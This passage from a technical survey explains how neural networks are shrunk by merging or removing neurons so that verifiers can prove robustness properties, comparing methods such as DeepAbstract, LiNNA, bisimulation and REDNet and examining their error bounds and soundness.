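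Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network, using 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 abstract neurons and 30 random groupings for each number. With more abstract neurons the output range became tighter, but solving time rose steeply. The solver, Gurobi, did not finish on the original network. The results also depended on the grouping, and with two abstract neurons the upper bound varied by a factor of two between random groupings. Boudardara and colleagues returned to interval weights in *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification* (2022), and published another merging method in *A Sound Abstraction Method Towards Efficient Neural Networks Verification* (2023).

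### Other sets of weights and other activation functions

Intervals treat each weight separately and so lose any relation between weights. For example, a network that adds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) computes the distance between x1 and x2. Merging the two ReLU neurons gives both incoming weights the interval [−1, 1]. At the input (1, 1), the intervals allow both weights to be 1, which gives an output of 4 when the true output is 0.

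Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, allow other kinds of sets. An octagon can also limit the sum or difference of two weights. In this case it includes the constraint that the two weights add up to 0, so the output at (1, 1) is exactly 0. An octagon doesn't improve the running example, where merging leaves only one uncertain weight. Polyhedra can express any linear relation between weights.

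The set must also include values between the original weights. At (0.9, 0.1), the running example requires w = −0.75, although the merged neurons have weights −1 and −0.5. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that for convex sets, an algorithm can compute the abstraction from a finite number of combinations of the original weights. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra are convex.

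They also work out which activation functions this kind of merging can handle. Their soundness theorem has two conditions:

- The function never outputs a negative number.
- For any list of inputs, there is a point between the smallest and the largest at which the function equals the average of its values on the list.

The second condition is needed because the abstract neuron must be able to take the average value of the neurons it replaces. Every continuous function satisfies this condition, but a threshold function that keeps inputs of at least 1 and maps all others to 0 does not. If two neurons being merged output 1 and 0, their sum is 1, but the abstract neuron can output only 0 or 1 at that input, and doubling this gives 0 or 2.

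Leaky ReLU breaks the first condition because it multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with 0. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and two hidden neurons receive x and −x. At x = 1 they output 1 and −0.5. If the network passes these values to two separate outputs, the outputs have opposite signs. After the hidden neurons are merged, both outputs are non-negative multiples of the same number, so they can't have opposite signs, and the abstract network's possible outputs exclude the true result. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for any activation function that takes both positive and negative values, or that breaks the averaging condition, some network and some grouping lead to an unsound abstraction, provided that the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals.

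If the outputs of an activation function have a known lower limit C, adding |C| makes them non-negative, and one extra neuron per layer is enough to compensate for the shift. For the hyperbolic tangent, the limit is −1 on every input, so the abstraction remains input-independent. Leaky ReLU has a lower limit only if the inputs are bounded, so its corrected abstraction is guaranteed only on the chosen input region.

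### Bisimulation

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) begins by merging neurons in ways that don't change the network's output. The method divides each layer into groups of neurons and adds up the weights that a neuron receives from each group in the preceding layer. Prabhakar calls this total a pre-sum. The grouping is a bisimulation if all neurons in a group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same pre-sum from each group in the preceding layer.

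For example, suppose one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from two grouped neurons, and another receives weights 2 and 2 from the same pair. Both pre-sums are 4. The two grouped neurons always have equal values, so the weighted total for each receiving neuron is four times that value. Replacing each group with one neuron therefore gives the same output on every input. This works for any activation function and doesn't require non-negative values.

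Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network that such a grouping can produce. It starts with large groups, separates neurons with different biases or activation functions, and keeps splitting groups until all pre-sums match. But exact matches are uncommon, so many networks would hardly shrink. The approximate version, δ-bisimulation, allows biases and pre-sums within a group to differ by up to δ. There may then be no single best grouping. If one neuron is within δ of two others that differ from each other by more than δ, it can merge with either of them but not both.

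In the running example, a and b differ by 0.5 in their weight on x2, so they can merge if δ = 0.5. The merged network is 2a or 2b, depending on which neuron supplies the weights. On non-negative inputs, 2b is never too low and 2a is never too high. In a larger network, the reduced output can be too high on some inputs and too low on others, so a proof needs a bound on the error. If the error is at most E, a verifier has to show that the reduced network N′ satisfies N′ ≤ 0.3 − E to prove N ≤ 0.3.

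Prabhakar's bound for a network with k layers after the input is

E = β·((2α)ᵏ − 1)/(2α − 1), where
α = L_A·s·w and β = L_A·(p·L_N·‖x‖ + 1)·δ.

Here s is the largest number of neurons in a layer, w is the largest absolute weight, p is the largest number of groups in a layer, and ‖x‖ is the largest absolute input value. L_A is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. It equals 1 for ReLU. L_N is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network up to any layer. The paper prints 2/α instead of 2α in the power, but the steps of its proof give 2α.

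The input size matters because an error of δ in a weight has a larger effect when the weight multiplies a larger value. L_N limits how large these values can become in later layers. Using L_N this way assumes that an all-zero input gives zeros in every layer. This is generally false for networks with biases, so their bound also has to account for the values the biases produce.

For the running example on the square of inputs, s = 2, w = 1, p = 2, L_N = 3.5, ‖x‖ = 1, δ = 0.5 and k = 2, which gives α = 2, β = 4 and E = 20. The reduced network is fairly accurate, with a true error of at most 0.5, but the bound is useless because the network's output never exceeds 2. The bound gets much looser with depth. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and an output layer. Even if its largest weight were only 1, E would be about 10¹² times β, so δ would have to be tiny for the bound to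 prove anything.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) instead computes the error by combining the large and small networks into one network with a shared input. It then bounds the difference between their outputs using reachability analysis, which computes the set of possible outputs. This avoids the worst-case formula, but the bound holds only for the input set used in the calculation.

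### Bounds that are exact at one chosen input

The bounds from merging can also be very loose. Manino and colleagues measured this looseness on four kinds of networks, used for aircraft control, digit recognition, detecting machine faults from sound, and detecting people in images. They sampled 10,000 points on the surface of a box around a chosen input and recorded the largest overestimate. Both the interval networks and those of Elboher and colleagues gave extremely large overestimates. Manino and colleagues' own abstractions, with about the same number of ReLU neurons, gave overestimates several orders of magnitude smaller.

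The GINNACER method makes the upper and lower bounds equal at one input, called the centre. It uses the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) to rewrite every neuron that is active at the centre, so that all remaining ReLU terms are 0 there. For the upper bound, it merges these terms by taking the largest weights, but only if the merged term is also 0 at the centre. For the lower bound, it drops the ReLU terms.

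With (0.9, 0.1) as the centre, both neurons of the running example are active, and the method rewrites the network as

N(x) = 2·x1 − 1.5·x2 + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(0.5·x2 − x1).

Merging the two ReLU terms gives the upper bound 2·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 2·ReLU(x2 − x1), which holds for all non-negative inputs. At the centre it equals the true value of 1.65, whereas the earlier merge gave 1.7. On R, however, it equals 0.5·x2, and its maximum of 0.5 is worse than the earlier maximum of 0.4.

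Moving the centre to (0.5, 0.9), the middle of R, doesn't produce a smaller network that proves the query. Neuron b is active there and a is not, so the merged term would be ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2), which equals 0.95 at the centre instead of 0. The rule forbids this merge, so the method must keep both neurons. The same restriction limits how much GINNACER can shrink larger networks. On a test network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it removed 86% of the ReLU neurons in the first layer but only 14% in the second.

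Manino and colleagues also compared GINNACER with FastLin, a method that computes linear bounds for one region. GINNACER's bounds were about as tight overall and tighter close to the centre, while FastLin's were tighter far from the centre on the larger layers of the people-detection network. FastLin had to compute new bounds for each box size, whereas GINNACER used the same abstract network throughout. The choice of centre affects where GINNACER's bounds are tight, but they remain valid for every input.

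## Building an abstraction from a set of sample images

An abstraction built from the weights alone has to hold for every input, including random noise that a digit classifier will never receive. Neurons with very different weights may still produce almost the same outputs for real digits, but a method that compares only weights won't merge them. In DeepAbstract, Ashok and colleagues therefore compare the neurons' outputs on sample images. They reason that in tasks such as recognizing digits or traffic signs, only finitely many inputs matter, and the network should work well on and near these inputs. The method can remove many neurons from a wide network with little loss of accuracy. However, samples can't establish the condition required for a proof about the smaller network to carry over to the original.

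### Clustering neurons by their activations

DeepAbstract works through the hidden layers from first to last. In each layer it takes four steps:

1. It runs every sample in a set X through the network and records each neuron's outputs. These form the neuron's activation vector, which has one entry per sample.
2. It divides the neurons into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts vectors together if they lie close to the same average.
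3. In each cluster, it keeps the neuron whose vector is closest to the average. This representative keeps its own incoming weights and bias.
4. It adds the outgoing weights of the other neurons in the cluster to those of the representative, then deletes the other neurons.

In the running example, suppose that X consists of the points (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Neuron a then has the activation vector (1, 0.4, 0) and b has (1, 0.6, 0). With k = 1 they share a cluster, and both are equally far from its average, so the algorithm may keep either. Keeping b gives the network 2b, which outputs 2, 1.2 and 0 on the samples, while the original outputs 2, 1 and 0. Merging by weights produced the same network, but that method had to use the larger weights so that 2b would be an upper bound. Clustering can also produce 2a, which is too low wherever a and b differ.

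The distance between a removed neuron's vector and its representative's is called ε, and in this example it is 0.2. (This ε measures a difference between neurons, unlike the ε that measures the size of a change to the input.) The theorem that bounds the output error on X adds up these distances from layer to layer. If the neurons in one layer are off by at most e, those in the next are off by at most

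|W|·e + ε,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights between the two layers. Ashok and colleagues print W without taking absolute values of its entries, which can make the bound too small for the same reason as in their bound for perturbed samples: positive and negative weights can cancel.

Because ε is a Euclidean distance, it combines the differences on all samples. If two neurons differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01·√10,000 = 1, a hundred times the difference on any one sample. Adding samples can therefore make the bound much looser even if the neurons match as closely as before on each one.

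The user must also choose the number of clusters, k, for each layer. Ashok and colleagues set a minimum accuracy for the network and, for each layer in turn, use binary search to look for the smallest k that keeps accuracy above that minimum. Binary search assumes that accuracy never rises when k falls. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold exactly, but found the results good enough compared with trying every k.

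They justify the search by noting that merges near the output do the least damage, because the resulting error passes through fewer layers. However, the printed procedure starts with the first hidden layer, so it could use up most of the permitted accuracy loss on early layers, where each merge does the most damage.

### Share of neurons removed on MNIST

Ashok and colleagues trained MNIST networks of different shapes and allowed test accuracy to drop by at most 1%. In their notation, a 6×50 network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

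| Network | Share of hidden neurons removed | Drop in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 15.5% | 0.40% |
| 4×100 | 15.5% | 0.41% |
| 5×100 | 21.2% | 0.21% |
| 6×100 | 13.3% | 0.10% |
| 6×50 | 5.7% | 0.10% |
| 6×200 | 30.2% | 0.10% |
| 6×300 | 39.9% | 0.20% |
| 6×1000 | 61.7% | 0.01% |

DeepAbstract removed a much larger share of the neurons in wider networks, while depth had no clear effect. It removed about 17 of the 300 hidden neurons in the 6×50 network, but about 3,700 of the 6,000 in the 6×1000 network. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that each layer needs a minimum number of neurons for the task, so most of the extra neurons in a wide layer are redundant. In another test, which let accuracy fall to about 95%, the last three hidden layers shrank to roughly 30 neurons each, whether they started with 50 or 500. But the reduced 6×1000 network still had about 2,300 hidden neurons, more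 than the 6×300 network had before any merging.

The smaller networks were faster to verify. DeepPoly took about 3,400 seconds on the original 6×500 network and about 820 on its abstraction. On the 6×1000 network it reached the one-hour limit, but it finished the abstraction in under 21 minutes, after DeepAbstract had spent 214 seconds building it. These proofs apply only to the abstract network, which is enough if an engineer deploys that network in place of the original, as Ashok and colleagues suggest.

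They give four reasons for not testing the ACAS Xu networks: the training data are hard to obtain, the networks are already compact, their size can't be varied to see when abstraction becomes useful, and the usual ACAS Xu properties are awkward to express in DeepPoly. The lack of data seems the easiest to solve. K-means needs inputs but no labels, so one could draw random points from the five-dimensional input range, much as *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* does in one variant. The search for k could compare the abstract network's advisories with the original's instead of with correct labels.

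The small size of the ACAS Xu networks is a more serious obstacle. Each has as many hidden neurons as the 6×50 MNIST network, where abstraction removed only 5.7% of them. Elboher and colleagues tested only ACAS Xu, so the two papers have no network in common.

### Lifting a proof to the original network

Ashok and colleagues run DeepPoly on the abstract network and then widen the bounds to account for the neurons that DeepAbstract removed, so that the proof applies to the original network. They call this lifting the proof.

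Suppose a representative lies between l and u over the box around an image, and let ε be the largest distance between it and any neuron in its cluster. A neuron in the next layer receives the representative's output multiplied by a weight w. The lifted bounds then include these terms:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| w is positive | w·(l − ε) | w·(u + ε) |
| w is negative | w·(u + ε) | w·(l − ε) |

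Adding up the terms and the bias gives the bounds on the next neuron's weighted sum. A ReLU follows in each hidden layer. The calculation continues to the output, where the proof succeeds if the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound.

As printed, the calculation passes plain intervals from layer to layer, so it would lose the linear relations that usually make DeepPoly more precise. In a worked example, however, Ashok and colleagues apply the correction only to DeepPoly's final bounds. On the abstract network, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 5 for the correct label's output and an upper bound of 4 for the other label's. Lifting changes these bounds to 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so robustness is still proved only if ε is below 1/3.

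They tested the full procedure on a 6×300 network and 200 images. DeepPoly alone proved the original network robust for 197 of the images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share removed | Proofs lifted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
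| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

Removing 14.7% of the neurons saved a quarter of the time and lost only two proofs. Clustering and lifting added 18 seconds. But removing 18.1% lost two thirds of the proofs, and at 19.4% none could be lifted, because the lifted bounds had become too wide. The abstract network itself had hardly become less robust, since DeepPoly still verified it for 196 images at 19.4%.

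Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons can be merged. Another abstraction of a 6×300 network removed 39.9% of the neurons and lost only 0.2% accuracy, but lifting failed completely with half that share removed. The choice of layer also matters. Removing 25 neurons instead of 15 from layer 3 led to five fewer proofs, while removing 50 instead of 25 from layer 4 did not reduce the number of proofs.

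A user could run DeepPoly on the original network for every image whose proof doesn't lift. This takes about 14 seconds per image, or 48 minutes for all 200. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, five images need this extra run, and the total time rises to about 37 minutes. With 18.1% removed, 137 images need it, and the total is about 68 minutes, which is longer than the 48 minutes needed without abstraction.

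### Inputs between the samples

Lifting applies ε to the whole box around an image, although ε comes only from activations at the samples. This can make lifting unsound, as the running example shows. Suppose (1, 0) is the only sample. Both a and b equal 1 there, so ε = 0, and keeping b gives the network 2b. The box of inputs within 0.1 of the sample, clipped to the square, has x1 in [0.9, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.1]. On this box b ranges from 0.85 to 1, so 2b ranges from 1.7 to 2, and lifting leaves these bounds unchanged because ε is 0. But at (0.9, 0.1) the original network outputs 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. Lifting would therefore give a false proof that y is at least 1.68 on the whole box.

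DeepPoly does not cause the error. Both neurons stay active throughout the box, and the DeepPoly bounds of Singh and colleagues are exact for such neurons. DeepPoly would correctly find a minimum of 1.65 on the original network and 1.7 on the abstract one.

Keeping a instead of b would have avoided the problem here, but not in general. If (0.4, 0.8) is the only sample, a and b are both 0 and ε is again 0. Within 0.1 of this point, a is always 0, so the network 2a always outputs 0, but the original network reaches 0.15 at (0.5, 0.7).

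Both cases contradict Theorem 3 of the DeepAbstract paper, which states that the lifted bounds always contain those that DeepPoly would compute on the original network. The proof in Appendix A.3 requires every neuron in a cluster to stay above l − ε and below u + ε over the whole box. Ashok and colleagues write that this is true by definition of ε, but they define ε using only the samples. In the first case, l is 0.85 and ε is 0, but a falls to 0.8. Neither the theorem nor its proof states an assumption that would guarantee the required bounds over the whole box.

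It would be enough to assume that each removed neuron stays within ε of its representative for every input in the box. This is easy to check in the first case. The weighted sums entering a and b differ by 0.5·x2, which is at most 0.05 on the box. A ReLU never increases a difference, so ε = 0.05 is enough. The lifted range is then 2·(0.85 − 0.05) = 1.6 to 2·(1 + 0.05) = 2.1, which contains the true range of 1.65 to 2.

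The formula needs one more correction, because merging adds outgoing weights that may have opposite signs. Suppose the output were b − a. The outgoing weights 1 and −1 would add up to 0, so the merged network would always output 0. The lifted bounds would also be 0, because they multiply ε by this summed weight. But b − a is 0.05 at (0.9, 0.1), which is outside those bounds. The corrected formula multiplies each removed neuron's ε by the absolute value of its original outgoing weight and widens the bounds by the total. For b − a this gives the range −0.05 to 0.05, which is sound. For the original output a + b it gives 1.65 to 2.05, which is tighter than before because it allows no error for b, the neuron that stayed.

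More samples would help, but the method would still need the assumption. Adding the corner (0.9, 0.1) to the first case would raise ε to 0.05, which is the correct value because the difference between two neurons that stay active is linear and so is largest at a corner. But the box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to add as samples, and when neurons switch on or off inside the box, the largest difference may not be at a corner. The method sums the differences over all samples, which gives ε some slack. That slack may cover the points between samples for many images, but this isn't guaranteed.

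Despite the gap, most of the results on the 6×300 network can be confirmed. DeepPoly had verified the original network directly for 197 of the 200 images, so at least 192 of the 195 images with lifted proofs really are robust. However, lifting is supposed to make direct verification unnecessary, and this check would be impossible on a network too large to verify directly.

A sound version has to bound the neurons over the whole box before merging them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* does this with interval propagation, which gives the interval biases of its abstract network. The resulting abstraction is specific to that region, and computing bounds for the original network's neurons uses up some of the time that merging saves.

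### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Ashok and colleagues also point out that DeepAbstract compares neurons by distance, so it doesn't detect the redundancy when one neuron always outputs twice as much as another. Chau and colleagues address this in LiNNA (Linear Neural Network Abstraction) by replacing each removed neuron with a weighted sum of the neurons that remain in its layer. They call the remaining neurons the basis.

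Let X consist of the points (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4). Neuron a has the activation vector (0.2, 0.4) and b has (0.3, 0.6), so a is exactly two thirds of b on both samples. LiNNA can delete a and add two thirds of its outgoing weight to that of b, which gives

y′ = (1 + 2/3)·b = 5/3·b.

This network outputs 0.5 and 1 on the samples, the same as the original. DeepAbstract would add the full weight of a and get 2b, which outputs 0.6 and 1.2.

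With more neurons in the layer, one basis neuron can help replace several others. Suppose the layer also contained c = ReLU(x1 − 0.75·x2). Wherever all three neurons are active, c is the average of a and b. LiNNA could delete c and add half of its outgoing weight to each of the outgoing weights of a and b, with no error on such inputs. DeepAbstract would have to represent c by either a or b, and would be off by 0.25·x2 either way.

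If LiNNA replaces neuron i with the sum of αⱼ times each basis neuron j, it adds αⱼ times the outgoing weights of i to those of j. The replacement happens after the activation function, so it works with any activation function. LiNNA also records the changes so it can restore neurons later.

Finding the best basis of a given size is NP-complete, so Chau and colleagues use two approximations. The greedy version tries removing each neuron in each layer and measures how well the remaining ones can reproduce the layer's recorded activations. It then removes the neuron whose removal causes the smallest error, and repeats. This procedure also determines how much to shrink each layer. As printed, however, the algorithm never resets the smallest error it has found, so later rounds can't find a better candidate and only the first removal has any effect. A working version has to reset the error in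 each round and skip neurons that have already been removed.

The faster version keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most across the samples, on the assumption that these carry the most information. In the example it keeps b, whose outputs vary more than those of a. It evaluates each neuron separately, so it may keep two neurons that vary widely but are nearly identical, although one would be enough. On a 3×100 MNIST network it took about 1 second on average, compared with 47 seconds for the greedy version, with only slightly lower accuracy. Chau and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

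**Choosing the coefficients.** LiNNA finds the coefficients by orthogonal projection, the calculation behind ordinary least squares. If the columns of a matrix A are the activation vectors of the basis neurons and z is the vector of the neuron to be replaced, the coefficients are

α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz.

They minimize the sum of the squared errors over the samples. In the example, with b as the only basis neuron, this gives

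(0.3·0.2 + 0.6·0.4) / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.3 / 0.45 = 2/3.

Chau and colleagues also tried linear programming, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. The abstractions were about equally good, but the greedy version took 5,130 seconds with linear programming instead of 47. Neither choice is ideal for verification, where the largest error matters more than the total. A linear program could minimize the largest error instead, but only over the samples.

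### Other ways to fit the remaining neurons

LiNNA and DeepAbstract both group or combine neurons by their activations and keep the incoming weights of the remaining neurons, except where merging in the previous layer changes them. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* tests the choice of grouping and the choice of incoming weights separately. It compares clustering by activations with clustering by each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. To build a cluster's representative, the method either averages the neurons' weights, or averages their activations and fits new incoming weights that reproduce this average as closely as possible.

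In these experiments, weights were particularly useful for forming the clusters and activations for building the representatives. DeepAbstract instead clusters neurons by their activations and copies the weights of an existing neuron. The experimental results may not carry over to the networks in most verification papers, because the fitting step has to invert the activation function. This is possible for sigmoid but not for ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0.

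*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer et al., 2026) merges ReLU neurons whose activations rise and fall together on a set of sampled inputs. The method replaces one neuron with a multiple of the other plus a constant, so it can also merge neurons that differ by a fixed amount. It then adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error. It also shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, so that each stays in one state on all samples.

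They used the smaller networks to plan the production of aviation fuel, where an optimization program searches for the cheapest combination of processes. Computing time fell by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. Samples are good enough here because the search returns a single plan, which an engineer can check by running the original networks once. A robustness proof, however, must cover infinitely many inputs, and the error on one of them can be large even if the average error is zero.

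### Inputs covered by LiNNA's error bound

Live Lab's *Abstraction of Neural Network*, the web page of the research group behind DeepAbstract and LiNNA, gives the purpose of both as reducing a network's size "while keeping guarantees". For LiNNA, the guarantee is a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. For a network with k layers after the input, the bound is

E = q·(pᵏ − 1)/(p − 1), where
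p = λ·(‖W‖ + η) and q = λ·‖W‖·ε.

ε is the largest difference on X between a removed neuron and the combination that replaces it, ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights, and λ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The term η accounts for the outgoing weights that LiNNA adds to the basis neurons, which can amplify errors from earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most p and adds at most q. The input layer has no error, so after k layers the error is at most q·(1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹), which equals E.

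As in DeepAbstract, the signs need care. Chau and colleagues compute η by adding the coefficients with their signs. If LiNNA replaces a neuron with the difference between two basis neurons, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so η is 0. But if earlier merges made the first basis neuron 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the replacement is off by 0.2. Taking absolute values of the weights and coefficients solves this. ‖W‖ also has to be the largest total of absolute weights entering any one neuron, because the errors of all the neurons that feed it can add up. The paper writes ‖W‖₁, which usually means the largest total leaving any one neuron and can be too small.

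Even with these corrections, the bound grows quickly with depth. If p is 3, the bound for a network with six hidden layers and an output layer is q(3⁷ − 1)/2 = 1,093q.

Chau and colleagues say their bound for LiNNA improves on the one for Prabhakar's bisimulation method in two ways. It doesn't need the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is a real advantage because that constant is hard to compute. They also say it covers a set of inputs instead of just one, but this advantage is doubtful because Prabhakar's bound can cover every input up to a given size. LiNNA's bound covers only the samples in X, and for those one can run both networks and measure the exact difference.

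The bound would be useful if ε held for a whole region. The proof treats each input separately, so it applies to any set on which each removed neuron provably stays within ε of its replacement. Recorded activations can't establish this. In the example, 5/3·b matches the original on both samples, so ε and E are both 0. But within 0.1 of the sample (0.8, 0.4), 5/3·b reaches at most 5/3·(0.9 − 0.15) = 1.25, while the original reaches 1.35 at (0.9, 0.3). A verifier using E = 0 would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 1.3 on this box.

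On real images, LiNNA's errors were usually much smaller than the theory allows. Chau and colleagues divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training images used to build the abstraction. They then took the geometric mean over the test images, which is less sensitive to a few large values than an ordinary mean. This mean stayed below 0.3 in all cases but one, even with 90% of the neurons removed. This is good evidence that the abstract network behaves like the original on typical digits, but it doesn't bound the largest error in the box around such a digit.

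## Building an abstraction for one region around an image

To make merging sound, a program needs bounds that hold for every input in the box around an image, not only at sample points. These bounds often show that some neurons are constant or linear over the whole box, so the program can remove them without introducing any error. Other neurons vary so little that the program can replace them with a small interval or a constant.

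### Removing neurons that never switch

In the running example, neuron a outputs 0 everywhere on R. Deleting it leaves y = b. The range of b on R is [0, 0.2], which proves the query. Outside R, the reduced network can differ widely from the original. At (0.9, 0.1), neuron a outputs 0.8, so the reduced network gives 0.85 instead of 1.65.

An always-on neuron is harder to remove. Its ReLU never changes its input, so its output is a linear function of the preceding layer. Passing this function straight to the following layer would create connections that skip a layer, which many verification tools don't support. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) avoids such connections by creating one new neuron for each neuron in the following layer. Each new neuron adds up the always-on neurons' contributions to its corresponding neuron and passes on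 the total with weight 1.

For example, take the inputs within 0.1 of (0.9, 0.1), so that x1 is in [0.8, 1] and x2 is in [0, 0.2]. Both a and b are always on there, and a single neuron can replace them:

m = ReLU(2·x1 − 1.5·x2), y = m.

The sum inside the ReLU is at least 1.3, so m always equals a + b. If the output were a − b, the sum would be −0.5·x2, which can be as low as −0.1, and the ReLU would wrongly turn negative values into 0. In that case, the method adds 0.1 inside the ReLU and subtracts it in the next layer.

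If k of the m neurons in a layer are always on and the next layer has n neurons, this step leaves m − k + n neurons. A layer of 256 neurons, 100 of them always on, shrinks to 166 if it feeds an output layer of 10. The layer shrinks only if k is larger than n. For this reason REDNet, Zhong and colleagues' tool, starts with the last hidden layer, which feeds the small output layer, and works backwards, so that each earlier layer feeds one that has already shrunk.

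Zhong and colleagues prove that finding every stable neuron is NP-hard. REDNet uses CROWN, which computes linear bounds much as DeepPoly does, and treats a neuron as stable only if those bounds prove it is. If the bounds are too loose to identify a stable neuron, it stays in the network, so the reduction is still exact. A slower version of CROWN with tuned bounds found more stable neurons, but not many. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, it reduced the 1,536 neurons to 901 in 3.1 seconds, while plain CROWN reduced them to 992 in 0.14 seconds.

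Because the reduced network equals the original on the whole region, it has no spurious counterexamples there, and a complete verifier remains complete when run on it. The equality holds in exact real arithmetic, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their software introduces rounding errors.

### How much exact removal saves

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on twelve image classifiers, with 24 to 37 robustness queries for each. They left out queries known to be false. The reduced networks were on average 10.6 times smaller than the originals, and 95 times smaller in the best case. The table shows five of the twelve networks. The times are α,β-CROWN's averages over the queries it solved both with and without the reduction.

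| Network | ReLU neurons | After reduction | Share removed | Time on original | Time on reduced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 35% | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 93% | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 6,495 | 90% | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 47% | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 97% | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

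CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. A residual network has shortcuts that carry values past one or more layers.

The time saved is much smaller than the reduction in size. The largest network became 40 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN ran only 2.5 times faster on it. One reason is that stable neurons never force a branch-and-bound tool to split into cases. Removing them makes each sub-problem faster to solve but leaves all the unstable neurons, which cause the exponential growth in the number of cases. Zhong and colleagues add that REDNet turns convolutional layers into fully connected ones, which can be slower to compute, and that the tool may split on different neurons in the reduced network.

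Abstraction made α,β-CROWN 1.52 times faster on average across all twelve networks. The verifier solved 346 of 359 queries within five minutes each, compared with 335 on the original networks. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier whose running time depends more strongly on layer width, gained more, going from 61 proved queries to 98. Of the new proofs, 21 were for the two CIFAR-100 networks, on which PRIMA had previously timed out on every query.

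For a third verifier, VeriNet, Zhong and colleagues report that the number of verified queries rose from 81 to 102, or 25.9%. But 18 of the 21 extra proofs come from two networks that VeriNet could not load in their original form, so most of the gain comes from a change of format. REDNet rewrites convolutions and shortcuts as a plain sequence of fully connected layers. To carry a shortcut's value through each ReLU layer, it adds a constant that keeps the value non-negative, then subtracts the constant afterwards. This conversion works for any layer that computes a linear function, but not for one that multiplies the outputs of two other layers.

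### Merging neurons with narrow ranges

Exact removal can't shrink a sigmoid network, because a sigmoid is never exactly constant or linear. It does flatten out near 0 and 1, and Ladner and Althoff observed that on an MNIST image, many neurons of a sigmoid network output values close to one of these limits. Over a small box around the image, such a neuron barely moves. Their method removes it and accounts for the remaining movement with an interval. For each hidden layer, it takes four steps:

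1. It computes a range [lᵢ, uᵢ] for the output of each neuron i over the input region.
2. It chooses one or more values v and collects the neurons whose whole range lies within [v − δ, v + δ]. Ladner and Althoff call such a collection a merge bucket and δ the bucket tolerance.
3. It deletes the neurons in the buckets, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.
4. For each neuron in the next layer, it turns the bias B into an interval by adding the possible contributions of the deleted neurons:

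B̂ = B + Σ wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ],

where wᵢ is the weight from deleted neuron i.

On R, a is always 0 and b has the range [0, 0.2]. With δ = 0, a bucket at 0 contains only a, and deleting a adds nothing to the output's bias, so y = b again. With δ = 0.2, the bucket also contains b. Deleting both neurons removes the whole hidden layer, and the reduced network outputs the same interval, [0, 0.2], for every input in R. This still proves y ≤ 0.3.

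The abstraction is sound, meaning that for any input in the region, the reduced network's possible outputs include the true output. Suppose that the reduced network's possible values for one layer include the true values. The neurons kept in the next hidden layer have their original weights, so their possible values also include the true ones. The true output of a deleted neuron i lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], so its contribution to a later neuron lies in wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ], which the new bias contains. The possible values of the layer after that therefore include the true ones, and repeating the argument extends this to the output. This argument needs only valid ranges and doesn't depend on the shape of the activation function, so the method works for ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, and doesn't need the non-negative outputs that Sotoudeh and Thakur's abstraction requires.

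The method represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, as TwoSafe does. Passing a zonotope through a wide layer takes a lot of computation, and doing so before deleting neurons would lose most of the time that deleting them saves. Ladner and Althoff therefore enclose the current zonotope in a box, compute the next layer's ranges by interval propagation, delete neurons, and only then pass the zonotope through the smaller layer.

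They describe the ranges from this step as tight, which is true if the values entering the layer vary independently. In deeper layers these values often don't, so the ranges can be too wide. The ranges remain valid, but a neuron with an overestimated range may miss its bucket. The looseness doesn't accumulate across look-aheads, because each one starts from a zonotope rather than the previous intervals.

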